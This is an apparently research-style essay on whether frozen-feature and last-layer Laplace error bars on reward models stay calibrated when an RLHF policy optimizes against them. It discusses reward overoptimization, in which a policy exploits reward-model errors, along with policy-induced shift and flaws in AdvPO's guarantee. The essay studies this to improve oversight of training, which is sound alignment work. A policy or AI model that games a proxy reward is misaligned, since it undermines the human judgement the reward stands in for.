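# Do frozen-feature uncertainty estimates stay calibrated when a policy optimizes against them?

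## What frozen-feature error bars measure and how a policy shifts their inputs

A frozen-feature error bar estimates how far a neural network's prediction may be from the true value, treating every layer except the last as fixed and known. It takes less compute than the usual alternative, an ensemble, because it needs one trained network and one matrix rather than several trained models. Researchers have used these error bars to guide trial and error in recommendation problems, to choose which pairs of answers to show human judges, and to keep a language model from learning to exploit mistakes in the network that scores it.

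The last of these uses involves a policy (a rule that chooses inputs or actions) and an optimizer that adjusts the policy until the network's predictions are high. This changes which inputs reach the network, so an error bar that was accurate on the old inputs may be far too narrow on the new ones.

### Features, backbone and head

In most networks that output a number, a long stack of layers called the backbone turns the input x into a vector of numbers φ(x), called the features (many papers say "embedding"). The last layer, the head, takes a weighted sum of the features, so the prediction is wᵀφ(x), where w is the vector of head weights. *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* (Duran-Martin, Kara and Murphy, 2021) makes the same split and calls the backbone the "body". A backbone can have billions of parameters, while a head with a single output has only one weight per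 feature. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a head of about 512 weights on top of a small language model.

Training often adjusts the backbone and head together, and the backbone is frozen only afterwards, to compute the uncertainty. The calculation then treats φ as a known function, like the input columns in an ordinary regression, even though a finite, noisy dataset may have shaped it. The only remaining uncertainty is about w, and it can be computed exactly because the model is linear with known inputs.

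### The neural-linear error bar

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, gave the name "Neural Linear" to this combination. They trained a network, ignored its output weights, and ran Bayesian linear regression on the outputs of its last hidden layer. The regression starts from an assumption about the world, namely that the true label of an input is a weighted sum of its features plus noise:

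y = wᵀφ(x) + ε, where ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

Before any data arrive, w has a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance 1/λ in every direction, so a large λ expresses a belief that the weights are small. Each training input then adds the matrix φφᵀ to a running total that starts at λ times the identity matrix:

Λ = λI + Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The entries of Λ grow in directions of feature space that the training inputs cover often, and stay at λ in directions that they never touch. The posterior over w, which describes what remains uncertain after the data, is Gaussian with covariance Λ⁻¹. A prediction is a weighted sum of the entries of w, so its variance is φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, and the error bar is the square root:

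error bar(x) = √(φ(x)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(x)).

This is the uncertainty about the underlying function. An interval for the next noisy label must be wider because it also includes the noise ε.

If a model has two features, λ = 1, and 100 training inputs that all have φ = (1, 0), then Λ = diag(101, 1), because each input adds 1 to the top-left entry. At another input with features (1, 0), the error bar is 1/√101, or about 0.10. At (3, 0), three times as far in the same direction, it is about 0.30. At (0, 1), a direction absent from the data, it is 1, the same as before training. Ten thousand more training points at (1, 0) would shrink the error bar there to 0.01 but leave the one at (0, 1) unchanged. A single training point at (0, 1) would reduce the error bar there to 0.71.

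The labels y do not appear in Λ, so for a given noise level the error bar depends only on where the training inputs lay in feature space, not on how well the model fits the labels. Riquelme and colleagues estimate the noise variance from the data, so in their version a bad fit does widen the error bars, but it widens all of an action's error bars by the same factor, including those where the fit is good.

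The error bar at (3, 0) is only 0.30, even though no training point lay near it. It is small because the model assumes that the straight line continues, so only the slope is uncertain, and the 100 points at (1, 0) determine the slope well. This assumption, called realizability, is that the true function is exactly linear in the frozen features on every input that the policy reaches. The formula measures uncertainty about w given realizability and has no term for the chance that realizability is false.

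### Last-layer Laplace

The exact calculation needs Gaussian noise, which corresponds to training with squared error. Classifiers and scoring networks usually train on other losses, for which the posterior over w has no closed form. The Laplace approximation replaces that posterior with a Gaussian. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) explains how to apply it to neural networks. Training proceeds as usual until the weights reach a minimum of the regularised loss. The Gaussian's covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, at that minimum, so the weights are more uncertain where the loss is flatter. The method works on a network that someone else trained, and the accompanying software applies it only to the last layer by default.

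*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes the resulting posterior as the product of a point mass on the weights of the earlier layers and a Gaussian on the weights of the last. The point mass assigns the frozen backbone zero uncertainty. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) gives the covariance of the head as (H + λI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the data term of the loss. For squared error with unit noise, H equals Σφφᵀ, which gives the neural-linear formula again. For a yes/no label with the logistic loss, each training example has an extra weight p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. That weight is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and about 0.02 for a prediction of 98%. The fit therefore has some effect on the error bar in the logistic case, through p, but the geometry is the same.

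### Reward models and RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, the prediction being optimized is a score for the chatbot's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes three steps. First, a language model learns to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Second, the model produces pairs of answers to the same prompts, people mark the answer they prefer, and another network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. The language model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

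The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, links scores to choices. If r is the score, the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

When a's score is one point higher, the person picks it 73% of the time, and when it is two points higher, 88% of the time. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, and the scores have no natural zero.

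A typical reward model is a language model whose head produces a single number, so r = wᵀφ and the last-layer recipe carries over. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, derives the Hessian

H = λI + Σ ω (φ⁺ − φ⁻)(φ⁺ − φ⁻)ᵀ,

where φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the features of the chosen and the rejected answer and ω is the logistic weight p(1 − p), which the experiments then drop to save computation. The error bar is √(φᵀH⁻¹φ). Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, sum over single answers instead. Their matrix is M = λI + Σφφᵀ, with chosen and rejected answers alike in the sum, and their error bar is b√(φᵀM⁻¹φ), where b sets the confidence level.

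These two formulas can give very different error bars. Suppose every answer in 100 pairs is polite, so both answers in each pair have the value 1 for a "politeness" feature. The differences in that feature are all zero, so its entry in H stays at λ = 1 and its error bar is 1. The corresponding entry in M reaches 201, which gives an error bar of 0.07 when b = 1. Only the formula built on differences reflects that the comparisons contain no information about what politeness is worth, since no one ever had to choose between a polite answer and a rude one.

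Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over answers that π produces, of the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become than it was under π₀. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting away. This KL penalty charges for distance and takes no account of whether the reward model is still accurate at the place where the policy ends up, which is the gap that an error bar is supposed to fill.

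### Proxy reward and gold reward

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that optimizes it hard enough ends up exploiting its errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced an affordable way to measure this, and later studies have reused its design. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score is called the gold reward, stood in for the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The policy optimizes the score from one of these smaller models, called the proxy reward, while the experimenters track how the gold reward changes.

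Gao and colleagues optimized the proxy reward in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In both cases, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, a decline called overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty coefficient). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then successfully predicted the outcome at n = 60,000. Proxies trained on more comparisons were better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. The KL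 penalty acted like early stopping. It halted the drift sooner but did not raise the gold reward available at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues thought this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ran a larger version, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K passes about log M, further optimization adds no gain and risks a loss. When the number of comparisons is what limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising that number to the fourth power, so a project with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion. Much of the appeal of a good error bar is that it could steer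 a policy away from spurious scores without new labels.

### Ordinary shift and policy-induced shift

A claim about coverage always refers to some distribution of inputs. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) says an interval C has coverage at level 1 − α if P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where the probability is over joint random draws of the training data and the test point. Because this probability is an average, coverage can be low on some of the inputs. A 90% interval can contain the truth every time on four-fifths of the inputs and only half the time on the remaining fifth. If all new inputs come from that fifth, coverage drops to 50%, although neither the network nor the interval has changed.

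Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, produced a drop of almost this size with real robot data. Their predictor was a fixed network that forecasts the features of a robot arm's next camera image from recent images and a command. They used conformal calibration, which sets an interval's width from the errors on held-out examples. From a pool of 192 recorded movements, they drew calibration data that favoured small movements and test data that favoured large ones, on which the network made bigger errors. As the two distributions moved apart, the coverage of nominal 90% intervals fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and then 55.0%. Weighting each calibration example by how much more likely it was under the test distribution brought coverage back to 91.0%. This worked because every test movement was also in the calibration pool. Mittal and Gupta chose the shift themselves with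 a known formula, and nothing in the experiment searched for high predictions.

That makes it a case of ordinary shift, in which new data come from somewhere else. Satellite images under cloud are another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers that had been calibrated on clear images. Under heavy cloud, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.403 with temperature scaling, the usual correction, and 0.400 without it. A Gaussian-process head, a flexible relative of the Bayesian last layer, roughly halved the overconfidence. Ordinary shift can therefore do serious damage, even though cloud cover doesn't depend on where a classifier is wrong.

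A policy that optimizes a prediction does something close to that. Fannjiang and colleagues use the example of an engineer who trains a network to predict protein fitness and then looks for a new protein with a very high predicted fitness. Each protein's true fitness stays the same, but the choice of proteins depends on the trained network, including its errors. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift; in RLHF and elsewhere, "policy-induced shift" describes the same mechanism. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point out that the observations are no longer independent, because each policy depends on earlier data, and that the standard reweighting of single examples does not account for this dependence. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses the problem for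 controllers that change from episode to episode. An error threshold that holds under one policy does not automatically hold under the next, so the paper adds a margin based on how far apart the two policies are.

Selecting an answer for its high predicted reward can itself make a calibrated interval unreliable. Suppose 100 answers have the same true reward, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and Gaussian, with exactly the stated standard deviation. A 95% interval around any one answer, fixed in advance, contains the truth 95% of the time. But if we pick the answer with the highest predicted reward, its error is on average about 2.5 standard deviations upwards, and its interval misses the truth about 92% of the time. The errors of a shared linear head are not independent, since they all come from the same w, so this example overstates the effect for frozen-feature models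 but gets its direction right. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that intervals can have valid coverage for any fixed policy, but using those intervals to select the policy voids the guarantee, because selection favours the candidates whose risk is underestimated.

In RLHF, this can happen even when the prompts stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which studies automated judges of language models, distinguishes a change in the prompts from a change in the answers. A new policy may write longer answers or adopt another style, and a judge's score of 8 may then correspond to a lower true quality than before. The same can happen with a feature vector. Each answer's true reward is fixed, but the average true reward of answers that share a value of φ depends on which of them the policy writes. Feature collapse, in which unfamiliar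 inputs are mapped onto familiar features, is the extreme case.

Ackermann and colleagues show that collecting more comparisons from the starting policy does not necessarily improve the reward model on a later policy's answers. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model converges to the best approximation of human preferences on the starting policy's answers, which generally differs from the best approximation on the later policy's answers. They differ because no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly; a setting that did would be best for both policies. The frozen-feature error bar still shrinks as comparisons accumulate, because Λ only grows.

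### Ranking, policy improvement and coverage

People who say that an error bar "works" may mean any of three things. They may mean that it ranks errors correctly, so it is larger where the prediction is further off. They may mean that training with it ends at a higher gold reward than training without it. Or they may mean that its coverage holds, so a stated 90% interval contains the true reward for 90% of the answers the optimized policy produces.

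The two-dimensional example shows that error bars can rank inputs correctly by error while pessimism and coverage both fail. Suppose the first feature is the length of an answer, and the true reward equals the length up to 1 and drops by one point for each unit beyond that. All 100 training answers have length 1 and labels that average 1. The fitted head predicts 0.99 at (1, 0), where the truth is 1, and 2.97 at (3, 0), where the truth is −1. Between those two inputs the error bar rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the error rises from 0.01 to 3.97, so the ranking is correct. Pessimism subtracts k error bars from the prediction before optimizing it, but for any k below about 9.9 the longest answer still scores highest, and the true reward falls from 1 to −1. Coverage fails because the truth at (3, 0) is 13 error bars away from the prediction. The example is built to produce these failures. A real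 network has hundreds or thousands of features, and one of them may well respond to excessive length.

Error bars can succeed at ranking or at policy improvement even if their scale is wrong, but coverage depends on scale. Dividing every error bar by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, and if the pessimism coefficient is also multiplied by ten, training produces the same policy. However, if the errors are Gaussian, the coverage of a 95% interval falls to about 16%. Tuning the coefficient until the gold reward looks good therefore compensates for any error in the scale.

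Testing whether frozen-feature error bars stay calibrated when a policy optimizes against them requires measuring coverage, but most experiments measure ranking or policy improvement. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, checked whether their error bar tracked the gap between proxy and gold reward, then used a human-assisted evaluation to compare the final policies. *RewardUQ* does measure calibration and reports small errors, but on a fixed benchmark of answers, deliberately outside any reinforcement learning loop. Its score also penalizes a bound only when the observed frequency of a preference lies beyond it, so an extremely wide interval gets a perfect score.

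Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so even with a gold model, testing coverage in RLHF requires the experimenter to pick one or to test differences between answers instead. The unit can also be arbitrary. In the setup of Gao and colleagues, the gold model always marks the higher-scoring answer as preferred, however narrow the lead, so the labels can't be used to determine how large a one-point lead should be. After the runs were over, Gao and colleagues recentred the reward models and rescaled the proxies on a separate set of graded labels. This is harmless when comparing curves, but a coverage test needs the zero and the unit settled before anyone counts how often the gold reward lands inside the interval.

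## The view that an error bar on the last layer holds for any policy

The most confident response to the worry about policy-induced shift is that a linear head makes the shift harmless. Its defenders can grant that the policy will move to unfamiliar answers and favour those whose scores are too high. But the uncertainty, they argue, is about a single vector of head weights. If the data determine that vector to within some margin, the margin implies an error bar on the score of every answer, familiar or not, however the policy chose it.

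### Why the uncertainty might lie in the head

Zhang and colleagues base their case on pretraining. A reward model starts as a language model trained on an enormous body of text, and its features are versatile enough to support new tasks with few examples or none. The head is trained only on the preference data, which are scarce, so its weights are the part of the model most likely to be wrong when the policy writes something new.

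Supporters of this view cite two lines of evidence from other work. When a network relies on a spurious cue, retraining only its last layer on a small dataset without that cue makes it much more robust. And when a strong language model is trained on noisy labels from a weaker one, researchers can still classify accurately from its features by fitting a new last layer to the correct labels. In both cases the earlier layers had kept the useful information, and the old last layer had weighted it badly.

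This is good evidence that an accurate head often exists for the data in those experiments, but the view requires one head that is accurate on every answer the policy might reach. The argument is also harder to apply to reward models, because Zhang and colleagues train the backbone and the head together on the preference data, so the scarce labels shape the features too.

Cercola and colleagues also put uncertainty only on the head, because the full Hessian is impractical to compute. Their reward model is based on a network with 70 million parameters, so its full Hessian would have about 5 quadrillion entries. Computing it would take a pass over a dataset that keeps growing, and the result might not be a valid inverse covariance. The Hessian of a 512-weight head has about 262,000 entries. This makes the last layer's uncertainty practical to compute, but it doesn't show that the other layers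 are certain.

### One ellipsoid for every input

The core mathematics behind this view comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. In a linear bandit the expected reward is w\*ᵀφ, where φ is the action's feature vector and w\* is an unknown vector of true weights. The learner fits an estimate ŵ by regularised least squares and keeps the same matrix Λ as the neural-linear model.

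Suppose that w\* lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate:

(w\* − ŵ)ᵀ Λ (w\* − ŵ) ≤ b².

The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the training inputs cover well and wide in the others. The prediction error at an input x is φ(x)ᵀ(w\* − ŵ). Multiplying and dividing by the square root of Λ turns this into a product of two vectors, Λ^(−1/2)φ and Λ^(1/2)(w\* − ŵ), and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds a product of vectors by the product of their lengths:

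|φᵀw\* − φᵀŵ| ≤ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) · √((w\* − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w\* − ŵ)) ≤ b · error bar(x).

The assumption about w\* does not depend on x, so if it is true, the inequality holds at every input simultaneously, including an input that an optimizer found after a long search for high predictions.

The remaining step is to show that w\* is in the ellipsoid with high probability. This is a textbook result for classical regression with Gaussian noise, but *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) points out that the classical ellipsoid is no longer valid when the training inputs are not fixed in advance. In a bandit they are not fixed, because each action depends on the rewards of earlier ones. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) list three earlier papers that made errors by overlooking this dependence, and then correct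 the argument.

Their repair starts from the exact form of the estimation error. Substituting y = w\*ᵀφ + ε into the least-squares formula gives

ŵ − w\* = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢεᵢ − λΛ⁻¹w\*.

The term with λ is the bias from regularisation, and it adds at most √λ · S to the radius of the ellipsoid if w\* has length at most S. The other term is a running sum of noise times features. Each εᵢ has mean zero given everything that happened before it, including the choice of φᵢ, so the sum has no tendency to drift even when the learner picks inputs cleverly. (Such a sum is called a martingale.) Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ it stays small enough, at every time step, for the ellipsoid to hold with

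b = R √(2 log( √det Λ / (λ^(d/2) δ) )) + √λ · S,

where d is the number of features and R measures the size of the noise. The noise need not be Gaussian, only no more prone to extremes than a Gaussian of standard deviation R. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) extends such ellipsoids to wider classes of noise.

In the earlier example with 100 training inputs at (1, 0), Λ was diag(101, 1). Taking R = S = 1 and δ = 0.05 gives b ≈ 4.3, so the guaranteed interval is ±0.42 at (1, 0), ±1.3 at (3, 0) and ±4.3 at (0, 1).

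A multiplier of 4.3 is larger than the usual 1.96, and the gap widens with the number of features. Even with fixed inputs and Gaussian noise, the squared radius of a 95% ellipsoid is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature, which gives a multiplier of about 2.4 for two features and about 24 for 512. With 10,000 adaptively chosen inputs of length at most 1, the formula of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gives up to about 40 for 512 features. With a multiplier of 24, even an error bar of 0.05 gives an interval of ±1.2 points of reward, so the interval is informative only where the error bar is small.

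At least some of this width is necessary. Suppose all answers are equally good, so that w\* is zero and every difference in score is error, and suppose the policy can reach any feature vector whose error bar is 1. The highest prediction among those vectors exceeds the truth by √((w\* − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w\* − ŵ)), typically about 23 for 512 features. A linear head therefore limits how much error the policy can exploit, but the limit is far above two error bars.

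### The contrast with intervals for single answers

An interval built for one answer at a time has no such ceiling. In the earlier example of picking the answer with the highest estimate from 100 equally good ones, the average excess was 2.5 standard deviations. It is 0.85 with three answers and about 3.2 with 1,000. This is the optimizer's curse, which means that the option with the best estimate should be expected to fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the term to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

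A simple defence is to widen every interval until all of them hold at once. For 1,000 candidates, a multiplier of about 4.1 is enough. The multiplier grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, but a language model has a great many candidates. If answers are 200 tokens (word fragments) long and the vocabulary is 50,000, the multiplier is about 66. The ellipsoid needs a multiplier of 24 with 512 features, and doubling the length of the answers would not increase it, because the ellipsoid's width depends on the number of features, not the number of answers. The case for frozen features should rest on this advantage.

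The guarantee also differs in form from ordinary coverage. There is a 95% chance that every interval is right, and a 5% chance that w\* lies outside the ellipsoid, in which case the policy may be exploiting the direction in which the estimate is bad. Averaging over one policy's answers doesn't reduce this risk, because they all share the same ŵ.

### The Bayesian version

The Bayesian claim is even stronger, because it requires no widening of the interval. Given the data, the posterior for w is Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance Λ⁻¹. The policy depends only on the same data and on random numbers independent of w. Learning which answer the policy chose therefore adds no information about w beyond the data, and the true reward of that answer still has mean φᵀŵ and standard deviation √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The plain interval of ±1.96 error bars has a 95% posterior probability of containing the true reward,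 whatever search produced the answer.

Philip Dawid described this property in a 1994 paper on selection paradoxes, and was uneasy about it. Senn's *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008) illustrates it with simulated drugs. The true effects have mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement adds noise with variance 4. Senn simulated ten drugs 1,000 times, picking one at random in half the runs and the one with the highest measurement in the other half. In both cases, Bayes' rule predicts a true effect one-fifth as large as the measured one. The fitted slopes were 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners' measurements were inflated, but multiplying by one-fifth already corrected for that.

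However, the 95% is an average over worlds drawn from the prior. Senn explains that using such a prior is like having already seen the true effects of infinitely many drugs, so the other nine in the experiment add almost no information. If the ten drugs may instead resemble one another, the other nine matter a great deal. In one of Senn's examples, the best drug measures 3 and the rest average 1. Treating the drugs as independent gives an estimate of 2 for the best one. If there are 100 drugs and they are actually identical, the same family of formulas gives an estimate of about 1.

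In a comment on Senn's post *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), Dawid warned that selecting by optimization can make the result enormously more sensitive to the prior, and that a convenient prior can then produce "formal posterior inferences you simply should not believe".

The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 answers each have a true reward of exactly 0 and are measured with noise of variance 1, but the analyst's prior wrongly gives the true rewards a variance of 1. The 95% posterior interval for each answer is then half its measurement, plus or minus 1.39. This interval contains the true reward 99% of the time for an answer chosen in advance, so the intervals would look slightly too wide in a calibration check on random answers. But the interval for the answer with the highest measurement contains the true reward only about 6% of the time.

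Frozen-feature methods assume independent Gaussian weights with a common variance of 1/λ, which is the kind of prior that worried Dawid. Zhang and colleagues describe λ simply as a regulariser for inverting the matrix. That is sensible numerical practice, but it gives little reason to trust the prior as much as the Bayesian guarantee requires. *The optimizer's curse* proposes a hierarchical model as a remedy, in which the data help to set the spread of the prior. This would help if λ were wrong, but it still assumes that the reward is linear in the features.

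### What happens when the reward is not linear in the features

Both guarantees assume realizability, meaning that some w\* describes the true reward. No w\* does so in the earlier example about answer length, so the ellipsoid had no true w\* to contain. The fitted head predicted 2.97 for an answer of length 3 whose true reward was −1. The ellipsoid multiplier of 4.3 widens the interval to between 1.7 and 4.2, which is still far above −1.

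Good features can make the misfit small. Let ε now stand for its size, so the true reward is within ε of some linear function w\*ᵀφ at every input. On the training distribution, the misfit adds about ε to the statistical error of predictions. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) notes that the average squared error of least squares is of order d/n + ε² when test inputs come from the same distribution as the n training inputs. This bound on the average does not carry over to the worst input.

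Their argument is easy to follow in terms of the error bar. Least squares can't tell misfit from signal, so it absorbs the misfit at the training inputs into the weights. The weights then multiply the features of a new input, which may be large or point in an unusual direction. Applying the same chain of inequalities to Λ shows that misfit can add up to

ε + ε√n · error bar(x)

to the error at x. The error bar shrinks roughly as 1/√n as data accumulate, so this product does not shrink. The number of error bars needed to cover it, ε√n, grows without limit.

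Suppose the true reward is always within 0.05 of an answer's length, and is 1.05 at length 1 and 3 at length 3. After 10,000 training answers of length 1, the fitted slope is 1.05, so the predicted reward at length 3 is 3.15. The error is 0.15 but the error bar is 0.03, so the true reward is five error bars from the prediction. With a million training answers, the error would still be 0.15 but the error bar would shrink to 0.003, so the true reward would be fifty error bars away.

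The size of the error depends on where the training inputs lie. Lattimore and colleagues show that a learner who can choose them can do fairly well. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, a classical result on experimental design, guarantees a set of inputs that covers every direction about as evenly as possible, and a near-optimal version needs at most 4d log log d + 16 inputs. Least squares on those inputs is off by at most ε(1 + √(2d)) anywhere. With d = 512 features, that is about 3,800 inputs and an error of up to 33ε. In RLHF, 33ε is optimistic because the training answers come from the starting policy and nobody arranges them to cover the feature space evenly.

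No method can do much better than this in general. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that reinforcement learning with good but imperfect linear features can need exponentially many samples. Lattimore and colleagues reduce the construction to a bandit. Each of k actions has a feature vector of length 1, and all the vectors are nearly at right angles. One secret action has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. A linear function whose weights w equal the secret action's feature vector predicts 1 for that action and at most ε for the rest, so it fits the rewards to within ε. A learner must still try about half of the actions on average to find the right one. With 512 features and ε = 0.5, there can be nearly 9 million such actions.

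In this example, the error bar doesn't reveal that the prediction for the secret action is wrong. After 100,000 tries that all returned 0, with features spread evenly over the directions, the error bar has shrunk to about 0.07 for every action, tried or untried. The model predicts a reward of 0 for the secret action, but the true reward is 1, so the prediction is off by about 14 error bars and the learner misses a good action. If the reward were −1 instead, the model would rate a terrible action as average, with the same small error bar.

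Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a distribution mismatch, meaning that the learner does not know in advance on which inputs its predictions need to be accurate. They rule out a failure of ordinary supervised learning, since a reasonable number of samples is enough when the data distribution is fixed. They also rule out ignorance of how actions lead to outcomes, which the learner may know completely. Before a policy has trained against a reward model, it is likewise unknown on which inputs the reward model needs to be accurate.

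Du and colleagues say that almost all feature extractors produce a hard instance within their construction, and Lattimore and colleagues add that random feature vectors are enough. Benjamin Van Roy and Shi Dong replied in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) that the features in the example are uninformative, even though they permit a close fit, and that learning becomes efficient when features are informative enough. Pretrained features are surely more informative than random ones. A misfit of 0.5 is also very large when rewards run from 0 to 1, and the needle in a haystack is the worst case by design. The 33ε bound is probably the better guide for a real network. Someone who wants to rescue the guarantee can add ε to the interval and ε√n to the multiplier, but that ε must hold on the answers the optimized policy will write, and the training answers don't determine it.

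### The theorem behind AdvPO

AdvPO, short for Adversarial Policy Optimization, is the method for which Zhang and colleagues developed their error bar. Its Theorem 3.1 carries the ellipsoid argument over to reward models. It assumes a network of infinite width and a positive definite neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how similarly the outputs at different inputs respond to small changes in the weights. With probability 1 − δ, the theorem then bounds the gap between the true reward r\* and the learned reward r by

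|r\*(x) − r(x)| ≤ b √(φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x)) + constant.

To its credit, the theorem does not assume that the reward is exactly linear in the features. The proof writes

r\*(x) = w\*ᵀφ(x) + w₀ᵀ J(x) (θ\* − θ₀),

where θ₀ and w₀ are the initial weights of the backbone and the head, θ\* is the ideal backbone, and J(x) is the derivative of the features with respect to the backbone's weights. The term with J(x) is the part of the reward that the frozen features miss. Zhang and colleagues show that it is bounded, replace it with a constant, and then drop the constant on the grounds that it doesn't affect comparisons between answers.

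The feature error depends on x through J(x), even though its bound is the same for every answer. For example, if the bound is 1, answer A could have a head error of 0.3 and a feature error of 0.1, while answer B has a head error of 0.2 and a feature error of 1. An error bar that covers only the head error makes B look safer, although B's total error can be 1.2, compared with 0.4 for A. Since the policy can change x, it can drift towards answers like B without penalty. Coverage also requires including the constant bound, even if the feature error is the same everywhere, because an interval that omits a possible error of 1 point is 1 point too short on each side.

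In *Neural Thompson Sampling*, a paper on bandits, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) keep J(x) in the error bar by replacing the last-layer features with the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights, so the uncertainty covers every layer. They call this difference from the neural-linear approach crucial to their proof. Their analysis still has a separate term for the network's approximation error, which becomes small only in very wide networks. The required width grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the number of rounds, which is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 rounds before any other factor, while their experiments use a width of about 100. Even this method, which has the stronger theorem, therefore works in practice for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

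AdvPO's matrix M has a separate problem, which the politeness example already showed. M sums over single answers, but preferences carry information only about the differences between answers. The proof of the ellipsoid follows earlier work on generalized linear bandits, in which each label depends on one feature vector. The proof's central quantity adds up, for every answer in every pair, the feature vector times the change in predicted probability when ŵ replaces w\*. The two probabilities in a pair sum to 1, so their changes are equal and opposite, and the sum reduces to one over the differences φ⁺ − φ⁻. The data therefore constrain w only along those differences. The step that turns this into a bound measured by M fails because M also counts directions in which no pair differs.

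Take 100 pairs in which one answer has features (1, 0.1) and the other (1, −0.1), with λ = 1. Summing single answers gives M = diag(201, 3). The differences are all (0, 0.2) or its negative, and summing those gives diag(1, 5). The two matrices lead to these error bars:

| Change in features | From single answers | From differences |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 0.58 | 0.45 |

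The first feature here corresponds to politeness. Understating its error bar is harmless as long as the policy's answers also have a first feature of 1, because the unknown weight then cancels when answers are compared, but it matters once the policy finds answers where that feature is 2.

This flaw is easy to repair by building the ellipsoid from differences, as *RewardUQ* does with its Hessian. The multiplier then has to allow for the flat parts of the logistic curve, so the proof divides by κ, the curve's smallest slope over the relevant range. Since the slope never exceeds 1/4, dividing by κ makes the radius at least four times larger.

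In practice, Zhang and colleagues tune b instead of computing it from δ. They try values of 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b² and keep the one that stabilises the uncertainty late in training and gives the highest reward on validation prompts. This is a reasonable way to tune an algorithm, since they found that a very large ellipsoid makes training too conservative, but the resulting b no longer corresponds to a stated probability. The largest b they try is about 3.9, well below the 24 that even an ideal Gaussian regression with 512 features would require.

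### Turning the error bar into pessimism

Subtracting k error bars from each prediction charges every answer for its own uncertainty. Some ensemble methods do the same with a multiple of the variance. The ellipsoid suggests an alternative, which AdvPO adopts. An imagined adversary picks the head weights within the ellipsoid that are worst for the policy as a whole, and the policy maximises its reward under those weights:

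max over π of min over w in the ellipsoid of { wᵀg − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) }.

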